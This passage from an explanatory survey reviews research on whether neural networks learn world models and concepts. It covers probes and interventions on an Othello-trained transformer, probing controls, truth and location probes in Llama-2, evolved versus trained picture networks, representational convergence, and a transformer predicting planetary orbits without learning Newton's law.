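The models may represent "inside", the concept that determines which objects change, even though the figure for selectors is low, because an overall distance can hide a small but important difference. In VARC's map of tasks, for example, tasks that enlarge objects form one cluster, and within it, tasks that enlarge objects inside a region are separate from those that enlarge objects outside it. The network seems to represent inside versus outside as a finer distinction within the operation of enlarging.

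The researchers made no causal intervention, so it is unknown whether the models use these groups to solve the tasks. Having the right rule may also not be enough to solve a task. *ConceptARC at Scale* cites later work by Beger, Yi and Mitchell in which models stated an ARC rule correctly but used it inconsistently to classify or generate examples, much as models can define a haiku and misjudge one.

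### Where frontier models stand

The ConceptARC-100 results come only from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers chose them so that others could reproduce the results, but the leading commercial models are considerably stronger.

Systems have now largely solved the harder ARC grids. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's competition system scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed 85%. Since the test tasks were hidden, the systems can't simply have memorised the answers.

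The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces single grids with small interactive games that have no stated rules or goals. Under the standard test conditions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8%. With software that lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6. A low score under the standard conditions may therefore reflect lost reasoning more than a missing concept.

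These scores don't show whether a frontier model would apply "inside" consistently across 100 different tasks, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't group its games by concept. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. It finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person tested. A model that had only matched the games to familiar patterns would be unlikely to play new ones so efficiently.

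## A model of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Unlike the ConceptARC researchers, Li, Hopkins and colleagues made causal interventions in their study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked for a model of the board in its representations.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a row contains, in order, a black disc, two white discs and an empty square. Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. If the first disc were white, that row wouldn't allow the move.

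A list of moves records where players placed their discs, but not the changes of colour that followed. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and represented each playable square only as one of 60 tokens. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

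To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the trained network on many games and record its representation $\mathbf{x}$, here a list of 512 numbers, after each move. A program that follows the rules of Othello supplies the true state of every square. For each square, a linear probe computes one score for black, one for white and one for empty, and picks the state with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that it picks the right state as often as possible, while the network stays fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new data.

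Li and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer of their own. These were the accuracies at the best layer:

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Nonlinear | 98.3% | 74.6% |

The linear probe gained little from the network's training. The nonlinear probe did much better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe may compute the board rather than read it from the network. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from any representation that preserves them. The nonlinear probe's low score on the untrained network makes this less likely.

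In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler answer by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

Some algebra shows why the labels matter. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. If the network represents $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe for black can only compute $am + bt + c$. Its scores are $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$ in the two black cases, and $a-b+c$ and $-a+b+c$ in the two white cases. Each pair adds up to $2c$, so the probe can't give positive scores to both black cases and negative scores to both white ones, even though the network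 contains all the information needed.

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

### What a probe's score is worth

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always get tag 17 and "ran" tag 3. The network can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

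Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang got these results for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

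All three probes predict the real tags almost equally well. But the large nonlinear probe also memorises random tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can make a control task trivial and unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag.

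A control should therefore match the shortcut that researchers want to rule out. In Othello, an obvious shortcut is to record who placed each disc and ignore every later change of colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that this information alone predicts about 80% of squares correctly. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining gap each probe closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{shortcut accuracy}}{100\% - \text{shortcut accuracy}}$$

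The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is worse than the shortcut. A nonlinear probe scored 89% and closed 45% of the gap. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% and closed 92% of it, so the network's representation must include the effects of discs changing colour.

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network's output depends only on $x_1$. If $x_2$ records whether a square is empty, a probe can recover this perfectly, but changing $x_2$ will never change a move. The untrained Othello network also contains information that it doesn't use successfully. A probe can read about three quarters of the squares from it, although nearly all of the network's predicted moves are illegal.

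### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its board by changing it:

1. They gave the network a partial game and used the probe to read the board, $B$.
2. They chose one square and changed its disc, for example from white to black. This gave a new board, $B'$, and a new set of legal moves.
3. They adjusted the network's representation until the probe read $B'$.
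4. They let the network compute its next layer and made the adjustment again, because later layers also receive information from before the change.
5. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on $B'$.

For the adjustment, they used the same kind of calculation that trains a network, but changed the representation instead of the weights:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

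Here $L$ is the penalty for the probe's failure to read $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step.

If $B'$ had $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the representation unchanged. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that at most 6% of the changes led to any mistake.

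They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. This is especially strong evidence, because the network couldn't have memorised which moves to make in such positions.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the representation at every layer. Changing a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one gave 0.02. They added the same direction for a given square in every game, but the correct effect of the change depends on the surrounding discs. The network therefore seems to combine the changed square with the rest of the board.

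In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used such changes to test whether a network can share one board representation between games. They trained networks on standard Othello together with a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the rule for legal moves also differs. Directions from the standard game's probe changed the network's representation of that variant's board nearly as well as directions from the variant's own probe.

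Another variant has the same rules but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares. The probes' directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical, but this rose to 0.98 after the researchers rotated one set to fit the other. Rotating random directions in the same way gives only 0.68, so rotation alone can't explain the match. The network had learned much the same representation of the board in both games, despite the different tokens.

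Chawla and colleagues note that changing every layer at once may be a stronger intervention than necessary. The results show that the board representation can control the moves, but not that every move depends on it.

### One board or many local rules

The interventions don't show how the network computes the state of the board. In 2024, a group of researchers examined individual neurons and concluded that the network probably uses many local rules, or heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact method.

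One neuron follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule doesn't check the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct. It also applies only to this part of the board, whereas a person who understood trapping would apply the same rule along any line.

The group found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found neurons that detected the pattern almost perfectly, often along with other patterns that allow the same move. Each of these neurons seems to contribute to the choice of a move, but none decides it alone. Switching them off in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage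 points on average and barely affected other moves.

Nanda and colleagues had already found a sign that the network uses shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use both shortcuts and the board, similar to the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe in larger models.

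One reply is that local rules and a board model are compatible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves, and local rules could carry out both steps. Another reply is that eight layers can't replay up to 60 moves one after another, so the network has to check many things in parallel. An ordinary Othello program would also look like many local checks to someone who saw only its individual steps.

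These replies rebut the claim that the network has no board model. They are less convincing as a defence of the claim that it has learned Othello's rules as a person would, because they don't explain why the rule about A4 applies only to that square.

A linear probe of the board state has 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these directions can be rebuilt from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. The network's representation of "A4 is mine" is therefore systematically related to its representation of "B4 is mine", though the network may still use separate rules to calculate them.

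The network's predictions also give a mixed picture. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the list of moves doesn't mark this. In Garg's tests, the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall and 98.67% of positions after a missed turn. It usually inferred that a player had missed a turn, but it predicted illegal moves far more often in those positions.

In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba added up the probabilities that the network gives to illegal moves. The total rose during the game to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the very low error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because the top prediction can be legal while many illegal moves share a small probability. Linear probes could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and playing out of turn. Cao and colleagues made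 no interventions, so it's unknown whether the network uses these distinctions.

Evidence from chess suggests that a network can do more than react to the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its output depends on these representations. But Leela was built to win games, so this doesn't settle what the Othello network does.

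### The same board after different openings

Predicting legal moves can be a poor test of whether a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

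They therefore tested longer continuations. If two openings lead to the same Othello board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should detect continuations that are legal on only one. Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the network trained on random games and to another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games:

| Network | Same board treated alike | Differences it draws that are real | Real differences it detects |
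|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network did very badly, even though a nonlinear probe could read about 91% of the board's squares correctly from its activations. This is another case in which a probe could read information from a network, but that didn't guarantee the network used it consistently.

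The score of zero for treating identical boards alike is somewhat harsh. The network learned to predict expert moves, and different openings may reflect the players' styles, which could justify different predictions for the same board. The test also counts a single conflicting continuation as a failure.

In a second test, whose results are harder to explain away, Vafa and colleagues had each network play out games but sometimes replaced its move with another legal one. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, the championship network completed only 66% of games without an illegal move. About 55% of 60-move games would have no replacement, so roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement included an illegal move. The network trained on random games still completed at least 97% of games without an illegal move when half its moves were replaced.

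The two networks had the same design, so the difference must come from their training. Random games include strange positions that experts avoid, and there were also far more random games than expert games. Even so, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that later evidence, including tests of adaptation to new tasks, shows that Othello networks have fragile board models. The weakness is greatest when different boards have the same legal next moves. Predicting the next move gives the network little direct training in telling such boards apart.

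### Places, dates and truth in large language models

Researchers have used linear probes to look for similar knowledge in large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2 to predict where places are and when people lived or works appeared. Garg compared their results with predictions from the spelling of the names alone. The figures show how much of the variation each method explained, where 1 is perfect:

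| Target | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Spelling alone can reveal a surprising amount, since a name such as "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. But Llama-2 clearly adds information beyond the spelling about places around the world and the dates of films and other entertainment. For New York City, the probes do no better than might be possible using only borough names and street numbers.

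Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They trained a probe on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. The probe was right 97% of the time, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than guessing. This suggests the probe found something more general than facts about numbers.

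However, the result depended on the training examples. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements with the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The probe that scored 7% was nearly always wrong, probably because it had learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

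Garg's comparisons include no interventions, unlike some studies of circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a calculation. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from such studies that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As with the Othello board, changing an intermediate fact inside the model changed its answer to match. But the researchers traced only one short chain of facts here, while the Othello tests covered thousands of whole boards.

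### What the methods find in untrained networks

A network with random parameters is a useful baseline because it can't have learned any concepts, but the result can depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Li and colleagues' linear probes classified 71% to 73% of squares correctly from an untrained Othello network, while Nanda and colleagues reported 34% to 37%. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about half the time, so the lower figures probably reflect a poorly fitted probe, and the higher ones are the safer baseline.

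Random networks can also yield features that look meaningful. A sparse autoencoder describes each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature and then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that features from random versions of the Pythia language models often scored similarly to features from trained ones. A random network still preserves much of its input, so a feature that responds to a particular word can have a clear description even if the network has learned no concept.

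Tests against known properties separate the networks better. In *SAEBench* (2025), features from a trained Pythia model did much better than features from a random one on most such tests, especially when a probe had to identify a property from a few features. The random model scored higher on one test, which removes features and measures how selectively this disrupts probes for different properties. But its probes were much less accurate to begin with, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

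## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull almost perfectly. People bred one of the networks over many generations, while ordinary training produced the other.

Each network is tiny and draws only one picture. It takes a point's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour as numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of what the network does. No one could make such a record for a language model. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so researchers can draw a picture of what any single neuron does.

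### Breeding a skull

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, each drawn by its own network. A visitor picked one or more favourites, and the site produced the next 15 by mixing and randomly changing the networks that drew them. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody needed a target in mind. In the skull's lineage, left-right symmetry appeared early, then something like a face, and only later a skull.

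Kumar and colleagues rewrote this evolved network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same calculation. They then replaced its weights, the parameters on the connections between neurons, with random ones. They trained these to match the skull's colour at 256 × 256 = 65,536 points, using gradient descent, the usual method of reducing errors step by step. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' skulls looked the same.

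The neurons in the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final layer.

### Changing one weight at a time

To test how each network was organised, the researchers changed one weight at a time by increasing amounts and redrew the picture. One weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole face and broke its symmetry.

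An apple from Picbreeder gives a clearer contrast. In the evolved network, changing one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple and does nothing else. In the network trained to draw the same apple, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem, and another changes the colour of the stem along with the background.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation entangled when features that should be independent change together, like the stem and background in the trained apple network. It is fractured when the network uses several separate mechanisms for one regularity. Their trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately, although one mirrors the other, so a change to one wing may not reach the other. Under the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults. In the ideal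 alternative, a unified factored representation, each regularity has one mechanism and independent features stay separate.

The pictures in the study are selected examples, but the researchers tried to show both networks at their best and released the full set. The trained network might still be well organised in a way that isn't visible in single weights, just as the Othello network's board was hard to read until researchers tried the labels "mine" and "yours". To check this, the researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions. The evolved network still produced sensible variations, and the trained one still produced distortions.

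A more serious problem is that the test closely resembles how Picbreeder's visitors selected networks. The site changed weights at random and people kept the results they liked, so networks that varied in attractive ways had an advantage for many generations. Gradient descent applied no such selection. The comparison therefore shows that a well-organised network can exist and that learning the right colours doesn't guarantee one. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent is defective in general. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. A 2011 experiment gave Picbreeder's evolutionary method finished pictures as targets, with no people choosing, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

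### Equal outputs, different organisation

The lookup table for addition gave itself away as soon as someone tried larger numbers. But two networks can agree on every possible input and still differ internally. A simple case is the absolute value $|x|$, which is symmetric around zero. One network might compute it with a single shared weight $w$, and another with separate weights $a$ and $b$ for the two sides:

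$$y = w\,\big(\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)\big) \qquad\qquad y = a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x)$$

If all three weights are 1, both networks output $|x|$ for every $x$, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Halving $w$ in the first network gives $\tfrac{1}{2}|x|$, which is still symmetric, but halving $a$ in the second changes only the right side. The second network is fractured because it stores the same slope twice.

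*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes a similar point about models of cause and effect. Two such models may have different internal mechanisms even if they predict the same result for every change to the things we can observe.

### What the difference should affect

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to harm generalisation, because a network that has learned a principle separately for each context may fail to apply it where examples are scarce. They also expect it to limit creativity, since inventing a new face means changing one feature while keeping the rest coherent. It should also make further learning harder. If a model uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another in physics, improving the first won't help the second.

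The study argued for these effects but didn't measure them. The weight changes come closest to measuring creativity, because they show which new pictures a small change can produce. The set-up could hardly test generalisation, since training covered every point in the picture.

Two of the same researchers, Lehman and Stanley (2026), later tested how the skull networks handled further learning in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained each network to open and then close the skull's mouth 30 times, using only part of the picture, and measured how much the rest deteriorated. The evolved skull stayed intact, while the trained one gradually degraded. Evolved networks also forgot less in three other tasks with the skull's relatives from Picbreeder, a butterfly and an apple. But every network forgot a lot when the new picture had an X painted across one side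 of the skull, a change that doesn't fit the evolved network's organisation.

The pictures of the opening mouth came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which gave that network an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model make new targets, one with a different open mouth and one with a smaller nose. The evolved network again forgot less in the end. The trained networks fell behind within 14 to 26 cycles on a measure of overall resemblance. They took 26 to 67 cycles to fall behind on colour error, because the evolved skull's contours shifted early on. Some other edited targets worked less well.

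The best evidence that organisation matters comes from networks trained entirely by gradient descent. When Lehman and Stanley penalised a network that draws a butterfly for treating left and right differently during its initial training, it later forgot 47% less. Training it to treat top and bottom alike, which is the wrong symmetry for a butterfly, made it forget more. So the benefit can't come entirely from other peculiarities of Picbreeder's networks. However, the researchers had to specify the right symmetry in advance, which isn't possible for most of what a language model learns.

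Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to encourage regularity without specifying it. They had a second network compress and reconstruct the first one's internal activity, and added its error to the first network's penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. A network with regular activity is easier to compress, so it receives a smaller penalty.

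They tested this on division modulo 97, which is similar to Nanda and colleagues' modular addition task. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With only a penalty on large weights, it typically took 98,000 steps to get 99% of the other half right. The best version of the new method took 8,000. This supports a link between regular representations and generalisation, but a compressor with fixed random weights also sped up learning in some versions, by up to about three times, so some of the benefit may come from restricting the network in almost any way. The method also made some butterfly networks more symmetric inside, though the results varied with the random starting weights.

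### From one skull to a large model

Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. The researchers also cited the Othello network's local rules.

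These prompts are weak evidence, because each was tried only three times. The sentence task is also harder than the number task, because replacing "I" with "You" in "I am coming" makes the next word ungrammatical. GPT-4 got the animals right, which Kumar and colleagues say could mean either that it had unified its arithmetic or that it had seen more examples. If both success and failure are compatible with fracture, only evidence from inside the model can show whether fracture is present.

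There are good reasons not to extend the skull result to large models. The networks are tiny, and Picbreeder's search is unlike anything developers use to train language models. Each network also learned only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded storing symmetry as a general rule. A network that had to draw millions of faces could use much less capacity by storing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on enough skulls might lead a network to do this.

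In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no organised structure. But three unrelated pictures share far fewer regularities than three skulls would. When they trained networks on single pictures with gradient descent and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, they did get organised networks. For the skull, this worked with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. Organised networks therefore don't require evolution or human breeders, although they may be hard to produce.

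The numerical scores in that study are hard to interpret. According to Do and colleagues, the scores are the share of weight changes after which a vision-language model still recognises the object. But in their published prompt, they ask the model whether the picture has changed meaningfully, which is nearly the opposite question. The pictures of individual neurons are clearer evidence.

Having people choose the pictures may still make a difference. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose them instead. One of the resulting skull networks was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no weights that neatly controlled the mouth or eyes.

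### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, despite differences in design and training data. Even image models and text models should converge. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as projections of the same underlying reality.

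The main evidence comes from checking whether two models place the same items close together. Suppose a vision model receives $n$ photographs and a language model receives their captions. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. Their average overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 1%. Huh and colleagues found that similarity rises as models get better at their tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

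Some of that similarity is an artefact of network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself. They corrected for this using the scores obtained when the items are shuffled. After the correction, most of the convergence on measures of overall similarity disappeared. The models still placed the same items close together, but the distances between those items did not match across models.

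Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend, because it was applied to the highest score across layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and overall measures compare different things, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that convergence wouldn't establish that there is a single reality behind it. Models trained on much the same internet could also converge on its mistakes.

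The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because large models could converge and still be fractured. Both networks for $|x|$ contain the same pair of neurons, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, so any similarity measure applied to that layer gives a perfect score. Yet changing one later weight preserves the symmetry in one network and breaks it in the other. Neighbour overlap measures where a model places its items, but not how many separate mechanisms put them there.

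Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence from language models on both sides. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and the days of the week. But in another study, GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have nearly unified representations of topics that are common in their training data and fractured representations of rare ones. If so, a similarity test on everyday photographs and captions would cover the topics whose representations are least likely to be fractured.

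## Planetary orbits predicted without Newton's laws

Kumar and colleagues expected a network with a fractured representation to do badly on new tasks that depend on a familiar principle. The history of astronomy shows how much a principle can help with new tasks. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity. His laws gave much the same predictions for the orbits. But as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out, they also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

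*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's laws. Like the potemkin study, which Keyon Vafa also co-wrote, it checks whether a model that does well on one task can use the same idea in another.

### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The planets' average distances from the star ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another because planets are so light compared with stars. Each planet therefore followed a perfect ellipse, exactly as Kepler described.

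For each system, the transformer received a list of 1,000 positions, recorded every week or every six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Their mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

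### The law implied by its forces

Newton's law gives the size of the gravitational force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

$G$ is a constant, and the force on a planet points towards its star. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the network to output the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. A much simpler method predicted the forces well with the same labels. This "oracle" received the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled points.

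To find out what law the network's predictions implied, the researchers fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies:

| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
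|---|---|
| Newton's law | $\dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The formulas for galaxies 2 and 5 also barely vary, because $\cos(\cos x)$ is always between 0.54 and 1. The true force is nearly 20,000 times stronger at 0.3 AU than at 42 AU. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

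Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the evidence, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one pool of test systems. If no short formula fits the network's predictions, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The results do show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

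The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network can't infer it from the coordinates, whereas the oracle was given it. The fine-tuning data partly makes up for this by including two known forces from every test system. If the force is $F_0$ at distance $r_0$, it is $F_0(r_0/r)^2$ at any other distance $r$ on the same orbit, so the masses are no longer needed. But the network then has to store those two forces, match them to the right orbit, and apply the inverse-square law.

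A second version avoided most of this problem by using pairs of bodies with similar masses, so both visibly moved. The results were nearly the same, and the formula was $F \propto m_1/e^r$. This force at least weakens with distance, but far too quickly. Moving from 10 to 20 AU should divide the force by 4, but this formula divides it by about 22,000.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is one of many quantities that depend on a system's state, the present facts that determine what can happen next. For an orbit, Vafa and colleagues define the state as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which checks whether a model relies on the state when it learns new tasks from a few examples.

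Their simplest case is a lattice, a row of positions along a line. Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads with a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" for each move. The frog starts on pad 1 and can't jump off either end. A listener who hears only the calls has to keep track of which pad the frog is on.

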